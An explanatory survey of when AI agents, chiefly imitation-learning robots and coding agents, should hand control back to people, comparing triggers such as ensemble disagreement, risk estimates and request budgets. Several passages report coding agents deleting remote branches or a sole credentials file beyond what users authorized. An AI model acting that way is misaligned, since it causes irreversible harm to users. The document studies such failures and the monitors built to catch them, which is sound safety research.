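# Deciding when an AI agent should hand control back to a human

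## What it means for an agent to hand back control

A hand-back happens when an AI agent that has been working alone stops and a person decides or acts in its place. The situations that call for one vary. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Sometimes the ring gets wedged against the cylinder's side, the arm is unlikely to finish alone, and a person at a keyboard has to steer it free. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the AI company Anthropic's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel version of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected some with a pattern match, and issued a command to delete them. It did all this without difficulty, but the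 user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and the deletion was irreversible.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. A robot's motors can count as tools. An agent's policy is the rule that turns the current state into the next action. For the arm, the state consists of the joint angles and the position of the ring, and an action moves the arm slightly or opens or closes the gripper. For a language agent, the state consists of the instruction, every earlier action, and everything the tools have returned so far.

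The decision to hand back control is separate from the decision about what to do next. Usually, a program computes a trigger signal while the agent works, a number or judgement about how the task is going, and compares it with a threshold. When the signal crosses the threshold, the agent hands back control. In *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), for example, a model estimates from camera images how far a robot has got with its task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot calls for a person when the estimate drops sharply, as when an object slips from the gripper, or stays flat, as when the gripper keeps missing.

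Systems also differ in who or what starts the hand-back. In an agent-gated system (robotics papers write "robot-gated"), the agent calls for help. In a human-gated system, a person watches and steps in. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), for example, the learner runs until the expert sees that it has entered an unsafe region. This requires constant attention, which becomes impractical when one person supervises many robots. In an externally gated system, a separate check decides when to hand back control. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to check the agent's riskier commands. This model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent's justifications cannot influence it. These categories can overlap, as Li and colleagues call their method robot-gated although its gate needs no access to the policy.

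### Imitation learning and DAgger

The robot methods come from imitation learning. An expert demonstrates a task, and the learner fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats this as ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that the states are independent examples, even though the learner's own actions determine which states it meets next.

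*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how mistakes can compound when a learner imitates an expert. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and the task takes T steps. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. But a mistake can carry the learner into a state that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it then goes wrong at every remaining step. Each of the T steps therefore has a probability ε of causing errors on up to T steps, so the expected total can grow as T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. The mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and the states the learner reaches is usually called distribution shift or covariate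 shift.

This happened in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track, a learner that copied a human driver did not improve with more laps of training data, because the laps were so similar that they taught it little about recovering from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the learner often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the demonstrations included no examples of what to do right beside an obstacle.

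The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and most later robot methods for hand-backs carry its name. It collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy run, and record the states it visits, including the bad ones.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
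4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

With one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after fifteen.

The mathematical guarantee also improves if the expert can quickly correct the learner's mistakes. Let ε now count the learner's errors in the states it visits itself. The extra cost compared with the expert is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If nobody can repair the mistake, u may be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow quadratically. An expert can correct a drifting kart but cannot restore a deleted remote branch, so a hand-back is useful in the second case only if it comes before the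 deletion.

Later theoretical work found the problem to be smaller in some settings and larger in others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning can also achieve error that grows linearly with the length of the task, if the expert is deterministic, the training loss is suitable and the class of policies contains the expert's own. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when actions are continuous, as they are for robots, the errors of a simple, smooth policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in their simulations. On theory alone, the case for correcting a learner in the states it reaches itself is stronger for robot arms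 than for agents that write text.

Experiments suggest that text agents also benefit. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a weaker coding model begin a task and a stronger one finish it, then trained the weaker model on the stronger one's part. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, this gave a relative improvement of 13 to 14% over training on the stronger model's complete runs. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) gained nearly 4 percentage points on the same test over the best competing training method. But in both studies the expert is another model and the switch happens at random, so the results don't show when an agent should ask for help.

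The original DAgger has no trigger either. The expert labels every state the learner visits, which takes a lot of human time, and a person who is not at the controls may struggle to identify the right action. HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger therefore give the person control for a period and train the policy on what they do, so a person or the system must decide when that period begins.

When an agent should hand back control depends on whether it is still learning. In training, a hand-back provides data, and even an unneeded one yields a few examples. In deployment the policy is usually fixed, so a hand-back can only prevent harm, and an unneeded one burdens the human for no benefit. Hoque and colleagues also suggest allowing more interventions during training than afterwards, but because the policy is usually better by the time it is deployed. The distinction matters less when deployed robots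 keep learning. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of 16 two-armed robots that share one policy, which learns from both human interventions and the robots' own runs. The policy averaged a 95% success rate over eight tasks, though this figure does not show how much the interventions contributed.

### Skill, information and authority

The person who takes over may supply a skill the agent lacks, such as freeing a ring that a robot arm cannot. They may supply information that only they have, such as which branches they want deleted. They may also supply authority, because an agent that knows exactly which branches the user means may still need permission to delete them from a server that other people rely on.

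Robot methods mostly address a robot's lack of skill, and the person helps by steering. In one exception, *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) taught a robot arm to wipe away a drawn line with a straight stroke, then had the expert switch to a zigzag. The arm could still make the straight stroke as well as before, but it had no information that the person now wanted something else. After the switch, their method asked for more help than an older one that measures disagreement among several copies of the policy, which is unsurprising if all the copies had learned the same straight stroke.

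With language agents, the balance is reversed. Anthropic sampled half a million completed turns of Claude Code and had Claude classify its reasons for stopping. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 21% it asked for diagnostic information or test results, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request. Missing credentials or access accounted for 12%, and approval before an action for 11%. None of these is a request for someone to do what the agent can't. The agent's skill may matter more when the user interrupts, since the most common reason for doing so (32%) was to provide missing technical context or corrections.

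A trigger signal that works for one kind of need can fail completely on another. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that held some junk and an old file with the only copy of a system's credentials. Three of the four agents they show deleted that file. They had still completed the task, so a signal that tracks progress would have risen throughout. Qu and colleagues call this a problem of authorization, not capability. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it did so 17.1% of the time when otherwise identical prompts left that passage out. The researchers built the scenarios to contain such traps, so the figure is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

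Confidence scores also become less reliable when a question leaves out information. A model can silently pick one reading of the question and be confident in its answer even when the user meant something else. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 clear questions and a second version of each that left out a key detail, so that the only right response was to ask for clarification. They tested 16 ways of estimating uncertainty on five models and scored how well each method identified bad answers (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). Every method scored lower when the incomplete questions were included. The method that did best on clear questions fell from 0.644 to 0.427, and asking the model to state its own confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.422.

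*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding a separate ambiguity detector improved error prediction across models and datasets. Relying on the model itself to ask for clarification works less well. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models asked on only 33.7% of prompts that lacked the thing the question was about. These tests used single questions, whereas an agent in the middle of a task can sometimes look up what is missing.

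### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whatever the signal, each decision to stop or carry on has one of four outcomes. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of which would go wrong if it carried on alone, and hands back control 80 times.

| | Agent hands back | Agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Alone, it would fail or do harm** | Hit: 40 | Miss: 10 |
| **Alone, it would do well** | False alarm: 40 | Correct silence: 910 |

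Precision is the share of hand-backs that were needed, here 40 out of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of needed hand-backs that the agent made, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Accuracy is a poor guide because an agent that never handed back control would make the right decision 950 times in 1,000, the same as this agent.

Precision also depends on how often the agent fails. If a better agent failed on only 5 of the 1,000 actions, the same signal would still catch 80% of the failures (4) and raise a false alarm on about 4% of the harmless actions (42). Precision would drop from 50% to 9%. As agents improve, a larger share of the alarms sent to the person on call are false, even though the signal has not got worse.

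The table is hard to fill in because once a person has taken over, nobody can see what the agent would have done alone. To avoid this problem when testing Reward-DAgger, Li and colleagues let simulated robots finish each run and noted where the gate would have fired. They scored the gate by averaging the share of failed runs it flagged and the share of successful runs it left alone. At its best setting, the gate scored at least 0.96 on each of four tasks, while a gate that never fired would score 0.5. Because the score counts whole runs, a gate that fires long after the object has dropped is still counted as correct, so they measured the time of firing separately.

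An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, so about 80% of the actions it gives an 80% chance of success should succeed. If only 30 of 50 such actions succeed, it is overconfident. Good calibration alone is not enough for deciding when to hand back control. An agent that reports 95% confidence before each of the 1,000 actions in the table would be perfectly calibrated, since 950 of them would succeed, but its confidence would not help decide where to stop because it is the same for every action.

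How much calibration matters depends on how the designer sets the threshold. The first way is to limit how often the robot asks for help. In ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor chooses the share of time steps at which the robot may ask, say 1%, and the threshold is set at the value that only 1% of past states exceeded. The signal then only has to rank states correctly. The second way, used by Zhao and colleagues, is to choose how often a predicted range of actions should contain the expert's action, say 90% of the time. The robot asks for help when the range needed to achieve this becomes too wide. The third way is to weigh the harm of errors against that of interruptions. If an uncaught error is 20 times as bad as an interruption, and the person would always fix the problem, the agent should hand back control whenever its chance of failing exceeds one in 20. This rule depends on the agent estimating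 that chance accurately.

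## Detecting unfamiliar situations: novelty and ensemble disagreement

A policy that copies demonstrations is least reliable in states that no demonstration covers. A natural signal for handing over control is therefore novelty, or how far the current state is from those in the training data. This distance is hard to measure directly when a state includes camera images, since two pictures of the same scene can differ in almost every pixel. Many robot methods instead train several policies (an ensemble) on the same task and check whether they agree.

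Hoque and colleagues compute novelty for ThriftyDAgger in this way:

1. Draw several random samples from the demonstrations, so that each sample repeats some examples and leaves out others.
2. Train one policy on each sample.
3. In the present state, compute the action that each policy proposes. An action is a list of numbers, such as how far to move in each direction.
4. For each number in the list, take the variance across the policies (the average squared distance from their mean), then average these variances.
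5. Hand back control if the result exceeds the threshold.

Suppose three policies steer a gripper over a table, and each action specifies how many centimetres to move right and forward. Above a block in its usual place, they propose (1.0, 0.2), (1.1, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1). The variance in each direction is about 0.007, so the novelty, their average, is also 0.007. Then someone moves the block to a corner that no demonstration covered, and the policies propose (1.0, 0.0), (0.4, 0.6) and (−0.2, 0.9). The variances are now 0.24 and 0.14, and the novelty is 0.19. With a threshold of 0.05, the gripper continues in the first case and hands back control in the second.

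Disagreement among the policies helps detect unfamiliar situations because training pushes them towards the same answer only where there are demonstrations. Elsewhere, each policy extrapolates, and small differences in training data and starting weights lead to different guesses.

### SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and HG-DAgger

SafeDAgger, the first of the well-known agent-gated methods, uses a second network instead of an ensemble. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained this network to predict whether a driving policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. They set the threshold by hand so that about a fifth of the first training examples counted as unsafe. In a racing simulator, a policy trained only by behaviour cloning drove the test tracks perfectly when the expert took over at the flagged moments,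 which made up 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

SafeDAgger saves a lot of expert time because the expert labels only the flagged states. But it needs examples with the expert's actions to train the classifier, which Zhang and Cho updated each time the policy changed. Their expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car, so the results don't include a human driver's delay in taking over. However, they also trained a classifier to predict deviations one second ahead and saw a similar trend.

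In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) let the learner act only if its ensemble's proposed actions have low variance and their average is close to the expert's action. The second test uses the expert's actual action rather than a prediction of it, so the expert has to supply an action at every step. *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that this avoids the delay of waiting for a human decision. But supplying an action at every step suits a program better than a person. In deployment, no expert is continuously at the controls, so only the variance test can trigger a handover.

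Menda and colleagues compared the two tests on a simulated pendulum. Its state is an angle and a speed, so they could map where each test let the learner act. They set the thresholds so that both tests permitted an equal area of the map. The variance test, using ten networks, permitted states close to the training data. The test that compared the learner's action with the expert's permitted scattered patches where the two matched by chance, and some of these patches were dangerous. On a simulated running robot, using the variance test also produced a better learner for the same loss of performance during training.

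In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over, and the system learns a threshold from those decisions. It records the ensemble's disagreement at each takeover and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values, which come from the best-trained policies. In simulated driving around parked cars, *HG-DAgger* reports 0.6 collisions per kilometre when the finished policy started in states below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above it. Departures from the road rose from 0.6 to 12.1 per kilometre.

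Designers can therefore set the threshold from a person's own takeovers instead of picking it by hand. However, the researchers used their threshold only to assess the finished policy, and left automatic hand-backs to future work. They also warn that the method doesn't suit settings where a person can't quickly recognise danger and react. HG-DAgger is still used as a baseline, for example in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026).

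### Dropout and density

An ensemble of five policies takes roughly five times as much computation to train and run as a single policy. Dropout is a substitute that needs less computation. It switches off random parts of a network during training. If it stays on afterwards, the same network gives a slightly different action each time. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, used the spread of these actions to judge when the learner could safely act. They later preferred ensembles, after a small test in which each method fitted a curve to eight points. The ensemble needed an eighth as many passes through the data as dropout, and its uncertainty looked more like that of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of uncertainty.

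*VR-DAgger* (2026) also uses dropout, but applies it after a failed run to find the three moments of greatest uncertainty, which a person then corrects in virtual reality. Nobody has to watch the whole run or be on call while the robot works.

Density-based methods compare the state itself with the training data. One early system set its threshold at three times the average distance between neighbouring training examples. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents a newer score, logpZO. A model maps familiar observations onto a standard bell-shaped distribution, and the score measures how far from the centre a new observation lands. This method needs no recorded failures, which are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect.

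### Familiar dangers and harmless novelty

All these signals treat unfamiliar states as dangerous and familiar ones as safe. Menda and colleagues justify this by assuming that the expert keeps well away from danger, so dangerous states are rare in the demonstrations. They acknowledge that the assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the expert must pass close to an unsafe state to finish the task. Hoque and colleagues give the example of moving a fork close to someone's mouth. Every demonstration of feeding includes that moment, so its novelty is low, but a small error there can injure someone. When they removed ThriftyDAgger's separate estimate of the risk of failure, leaving only novelty, the trained robot threaded the ring in 49 of 100 runs, down from 73.

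False alarms are also common, because modern policies often cope with things they have never seen. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors on robots in altered scenes, for example with fruit or a pan added to the background. Two detectors that looked only for unfamiliar observations raised false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful runs. A method based on disagreement between two policies did so in 19%.

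*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tries to distinguish novelty from failure by combining two signals: several unfamiliar observations in a row and high uncertainty about which action to take. In its tests, the combination predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods, though only for policies trained on a single task.

The policies in an ensemble can also agree and all be wrong. If none of the demonstrations shows that a cup is fragile, resampling them won't produce a policy that handles it gently, and all the policies may agree on a grip that breaks it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) provides indirect evidence from five copies of a model that predicts what will happen in a scene. The copies' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their error on behaviour like that in the training data, but only 0.03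 on random behaviour. This suggests that disagreement can stop indicating error in unfamiliar states, where a trigger most depends on it. However, the result doesn't prove that the copies made the same mistakes, and the models predict scenes instead of choosing actions.

### Several valid actions

If a robot can go around an obstacle on either side and the demonstrations include both, two well-trained policies may choose different sides. The variance between their actions is then high, although either choice would work. EnsembleDAgger assumes that the expert mostly acts in one way, but human demonstrators often don't.

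Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, studied this with a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block into place. In one version, a single expert always rotated the block counter-clockwise. In the other, two experts alternated, each rotating it in a different direction. The researchers let the trained policies complete 100 runs alone and recorded when each signal would have triggered a request for help.

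| | One expert: failed runs flagged | One expert: successful runs flagged | Two experts: failed runs flagged | Two experts: successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ensemble of five policies** | 100% | 89% | 29% | 10% |
| **ThriftyDAgger** | 100% | 98% | 58% | 34% |
| **Diff-DAgger** | 83% | 8% | 100% | 48% |

With one expert, the ensemble caught every failure only because it asked for help in nearly every run. With two, it missed 71% of failures. Lee and colleagues attribute the misses to high variance in the training data. The threshold is a percentile of that variance, so when the policies already disagree about familiar states, it can be too high for the ensemble to flag real failures.

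Diff-DAgger needs only one policy, a diffusion policy, which generates a sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To check a proposed sequence, the method adds noise to it again and measures the network's error in predicting that noise. The error should be small for anything that resembles the training data, so if the demonstrations include going left and going right, both can have a low error. The robot hands back control if the error exceeds, say, the 99th percentile of errors on the training data for two steps in a row.

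In one run, a charger began to slip from the gripper, and Diff-DAgger called for help at 9.1 seconds. ThriftyDAgger called at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped the charger, and the ensemble never called. Diff-DAgger also took about an eighth of the time to update because it had only one policy to train. But with two experts, it would still have interrupted almost half of the successful runs, and it used different percentiles and numbers of steps for different tasks.

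### Large pre-trained policies

Many robots now run vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into the next several actions. Training five of these from scratch would be extremely expensive, so Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pre-trained model twice on the same data, in a different order each time. Their models generate actions by flow matching, which resembles diffusion. The network starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them until they form a plan. The method follows one copy's adjustments and computes, at each step, how the other copy would have adjusted the same numbers. The trigger signal is the sum of the squared differences, with more weight on later steps. If both copies have learned the same mix of valid routes, their adjustments match and the signal stays low.

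This gave a balanced accuracy (the same averaged score as in the Reward-DAgger test) of 72% across simulated and real tasks, 8 points above the best alternative. It left 81% of successful runs alone, so it must have caught only about 63% of failures if both figures cover the same runs. On the real robot, two copies gave a balanced accuracy of 73%, and the second copy added 89 milliseconds to each round of planning. Four copies raised balanced accuracy to 78% but added 251 milliseconds. Slightly altering one model's weights at random added 29 milliseconds and gave 68%. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also uses altered weights, and *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) estimates uncertainty from a probability distribution over the weights.

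Some methods need neither copies nor altered weights. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how far the features in the model's last layer are from those in its training data, and checks whether successive plans agree where they overlap. Comparing several plans sampled from a single VLA is less informative because, as *LM-X* (2026) points out, variety among them can mean either that the model knows several good actions or that it can't control the robot reliably.

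Other detectors learn to recognize failure. *SAFE* (2025) trained a detector on a VLA's internal features from successful and failed runs, and found that these features contain information about failure that transfers to new tasks. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty about each piece of its output to decide when to ask for help, and worked most reliably with detailed labels. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a small network predicts failure from a VLA's internal layers, with upper limits on its rates of misses and false alarms. On unseen tasks, these limits held in up to 86% of runs, against at most 21% for earlier methods, but the detector needs examples of failure to learn from.

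Detection can already save human effort. *ARMADA* (2025) runs several robots at once and calls a person only when its detector flags a failure. It reports nearly 95% detection accuracy on four real tasks, and less than half as many interventions as earlier methods. These results don't show that its detector is better than Römer and colleagues' detector, because they tested on different tasks and deliberately altered the scenes.

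### Thresholds that go out of date

Menda and colleagues offered no method for choosing their thresholds, and newer signals have only partly solved the problem. A threshold that suits an early policy may not suit a later one. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found that fixed thresholds failed to adapt as a simulated driving policy improved, and that uncertainty scores didn't match when people would step in.

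Li and colleagues had the same problem with real robot arms running a VLA. They left out three detectors, including logpZO, because the 20 runs available after each update were too few to recalibrate them reliably. Of the detectors they tested, ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often triggered requests for help during runs that were going well. Reward-DAgger rarely did, and its thresholds stayed fixed throughout. But it tracks progress, so it reacts only after something has gone wrong, and the robot can repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the detector triggers. A novelty signal can at least warn the operator before the first mistake.

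Good ranking doesn't prevent unnecessary calls either. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a score that ranks risky steps well but still produces frequent warnings in undisturbed runs. Rare failures also lower precision, as in the earlier example of 1,000 actions. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) compares detectors at a false-alarm rate of about 10%. One VLA, π0.5, failed in only 58 of 1,936 runs on a standard set of simulated tasks. At that false-alarm rate, a detector that caught all 58 failures would also flag about 182 successful runs, so only about one alarm in four would correspond to a real failure. On a harder set, where π0.5 failed in 190 of 836 runs, about three in four alarms would be correct if the detector caught every failure.

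## ThriftyDAgger: predicting failure and spending a fixed budget

A novelty signal misses situations that are familiar but dangerous, so ThriftyDAgger also estimates risk, the chance that the robot will fail if it continues alone. It sets the thresholds for both signals based on the supervisor's budget for requests.

### Estimating the risk of failure

Hoque and colleagues argue that SafeDAgger relies on a poor measure of danger, the difference between the robot's action and the expert's. A gripper moving through empty air can stray from the expert's path without harm, while a much smaller error can ruin a grasp. ThriftyDAgger instead estimates whether the robot will reach its goal.

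A neural network, Q(s, a), estimates the probability that the robot will complete the task if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy. Each step remaining before the goal multiplies this probability by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9999 and at most 175 steps, the discount lowers the estimate by less than 2%, so Q is close to the undiscounted probability of success. The risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where a is the action the robot proposes.

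Nobody knows the true probability for any given state, so the network learns partly from its own later predictions, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. For each recorded step from a state s to the next state s′, the training target is:

- 1, if s is a goal state
- γ × Q(s′, a′) otherwise, where a′ is the action the robot would take in s′

Training reduces the squared difference between Q and this target. If the ring is over the cylinder at step 50, the target there is 1, so the target at step 49 approaches 0.9999. Over many updates, high values spread back along the steps that led to success. When the ring is wedged against the cylinder, the robot's runs rarely reach the goal, so few high values spread back and the estimate should stay low.

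Some recorded steps come from the person, but a′ is always the robot's own choice, so the estimate reflects the robot's skill. Because that skill changes with training, Hoque and colleagues ran the current policy for ten test episodes every 2,000 steps and used the results to update the network. The method also needs a way to recognise a goal state, which is easier in a simulator than in a real setting such as a kitchen.

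The robot hands back control if either the novelty or the risk of its current state exceeds a threshold. The researchers trust the risk estimate only near its training data, and elsewhere the novelty signal should trigger a hand-back. The rule for resuming is stricter, because the robot takes over again only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median for past states. With a budget of 1%, a robot that stopped because it was in the riskiest 1% of states has to reach the safer half before it continues. This makes interventions longer but less frequent.

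### Turning a budget into thresholds

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as B = C × (L + I). C is the expected number of times per episode that the person has to take over. L is the time lost switching to the person and back, and I is the average number of actions the person takes per intervention, both in time steps. If the person takes over twice, with 10 steps of switching and 15 of steering each time, the burden is 2 × (10 + 15) = 50 steps. If switching takes much longer than steering, the burden depends mainly on C, so the algorithm limits how often the robot hands over control.

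If the budget is 1% of time steps, the algorithm sets each threshold at the value that only 1% of past states exceeded, and recomputes it after every episode. The table applies a 20% budget to ten invented risk scores, first for a poor policy and then for a good one.

| | Risk in ten past states | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Early policy** | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.70 |
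| **Later policy** | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.05 |

In both rows, two of the ten states exceed the threshold. But the early policy continues alone with an estimated 70% chance of failing, while the later one asks for help when the estimate is 8%. If failures are equally bad in both cases and interruptions equally disruptive, at least one of these thresholds is wrong. The budget determines how often the robot asks, so the level of risk at which it asks depends on the other states it has encountered.

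Setting a budget is still useful when human time is scarce. A supervisor is more likely to know how many calls they can take in an hour than what probability of failure is acceptable. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could vary, such as by allowing fewer calls at night.

The robot may exceed its budget because either of two triggers can make it ask for help. With a 1% budget, it asks at 1% of steps if the most novel 1% of states are also the riskiest 1%, and at 2% if the two groups don't overlap. When the researchers tested the method on threading a ring over a cylinder, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, a total of 1.94%. They describe both rates as approximately within the 1% budget, which is true of each rate but not of their sum. Their totals, 84 interventions in 5,847 robot steps, give a lower rate of 1.4%, perhaps because both signals sometimes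 exceeded their thresholds together. To be sure of staying near 1% overall, a supervisor would have to give each signal a budget of about 0.5%.

The budget also doesn't limit how long the person steers. In the same experiment, the person was in control for 42% of the 10,000 training steps.

### How well the trained robots performed

For the ring task, a person first gave 30 demonstrations. Each method then ran for 10,000 steps, with the person taking over through a keyboard. The comparison included LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger with a stricter rule for resuming, and two versions of ThriftyDAgger that each lacked one signal. Afterwards, Hoque and colleagues tested every trained policy in 100 runs alone and 20 runs with a person available. The table's counts of human actions exclude the demonstrations, which were the same for all six methods.

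| | Human actions in training | Interventions in training | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ThriftyDAgger** | 4,153 | 84 | 73 | 20 |
| **HG-DAgger** | 1,705 | 124 | 57 | 20 |
| **LazyDAgger** | 996 | 82 | 48 | 11 |
| **SafeDAgger** | 1,540 | 334 | 24 | 17 |
| **Without novelty** | 2,555 | 60 | 49 | 12 |
| **Without risk** | 936 | 87 | 49 | 18 |

ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded most often on its own and never failed when it could ask for help. Removing novelty reduced its successes without help as much as removing risk did. With help available, novelty seems to have mattered more, since the version without it asked too rarely and failed in 8 of 20 runs. The pattern was similar when a simulated robot stacked one block on another. Without help, the full method succeeded in 52 of 100 runs, the version without risk in 31 and the version without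 novelty in 8.

But ThriftyDAgger also learned from about 2.4 times as much human data as HG-DAgger. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the version without novelty received almost three times as many human actions as the version without risk and did no better when running without human help. A policy trained only on demonstrations, 45 instead of 30, succeeded in just 24 runs. But none of the methods compared with ThriftyDAgger had as much corrective data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its 16-run lead over HG-DAgger came from asking for help at better moments.

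The main results also make ThriftyDAgger's requests look rarer than they were. They give 0.88 interventions per episode for ThriftyDAgger and 1.46 for LazyDAgger, but count only successful episodes, because failed episodes run until the time limit and would inflate the figures. LazyDAgger failed in 30 of its 67 training episodes. Over all episodes, ThriftyDAgger made 84 requests and LazyDAgger made 82. Humans took 43.6 actions per successful episode with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 13.2 with LazyDAgger, 19.8 with SafeDAgger and 20.3 with HG-DAgger.

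ThriftyDAgger needed 250 fewer interventions than SafeDAgger over the whole of training, but 2,613 more human actions. Under the burden formula, it was therefore less of a burden only if each switch counted as more than about 10 steps. It was more of a burden than LazyDAgger however many steps a switch counted as, though it produced a better policy. The break-even point against HG-DAgger was about 61 steps, but the formula leaves out the constant watching that HG-DAgger requires.

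The comparison with SafeDAgger also partly reflects the choice of thresholds. Hoque and colleagues kept SafeDAgger's recommended threshold, which marks about 20% of states as unsafe, but gave each of ThriftyDAgger's signals a budget of 1%. They didn't test SafeDAgger with a threshold set by the same budget rule. The totals suggest that each method was trained only once, so the results don't show how much a second run would have changed the ranking.

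In two other tasks, ThriftyDAgger had little or no advantage over HG-DAgger. On a surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, the two methods used similar amounts of human data (347 and 301 actions after the demonstrations). ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 12 of 15 runs and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With human help, both succeeded in all 15. In block stacking, HG-DAgger did slightly better (56 successes out of 100 against 52) with about a third less human data. The better-supported claim is therefore that ThriftyDAgger can roughly match a person's own choice of when to step in, without the person having to watch.

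### Ten people and three robots

A user study tested this more directly. Ten participants, some with no experience of robotics, each supervised three simulated robots threading rings. With the three agent-gated methods, they played a card-matching memory game until they heard a chime, which meant that a robot needed help. Robots that requested help at the same time waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots throughout and couldn't play. Every participant tried all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each.

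| Average per participant | ThriftyDAgger | LazyDAgger | SafeDAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rings threaded** | 9.2 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| **Card pairs found** | 33.0 | 20.9 | 17.7 | – |
| **Interventions** | 7.9 | 10.0 | 22.1 | 10.6 |
| **Human actions** | 179 | 220 | 234 | 198 |
| **Seconds spent steering** | 365 | 415 | 448 | 533 |

Participants threaded 80% more rings and found 58% more pairs with ThriftyDAgger than with LazyDAgger. More human help can't explain this result, because ThriftyDAgger used the fewest human actions here. Participants also reported less mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. They complained that SafeDAgger kept interrupting the game and asking for help in very similar states.

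Ten people is a small sample, and the memory game is only a substitute for real work. SafeDAgger's generous threshold again made frequent interruptions likely. But the study measured the combined output of a person and several robots, which is what an agent-gated method is supposed to improve. Most later robot papers report only how well the trained policy performs.

### Later comparisons with equal human data

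More recent studies give each method the same allowance of expert help, which makes it easier to separate the effect of good timing from that of extra data. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, which introduces a method called AIM, allowed 2,000 steps of expert involvement in a driving simulator. ThriftyDAgger's policy then completed 58% of test drives, against 60% for EnsembleDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. The HG-DAgger expert watched for all 2,000 steps but drove for only about 900 of them. These results suggest that ThriftyDAgger's lead in the ring task came partly from extra data. AIM's policy completed 82% of test drives, close to the expert's 84%.

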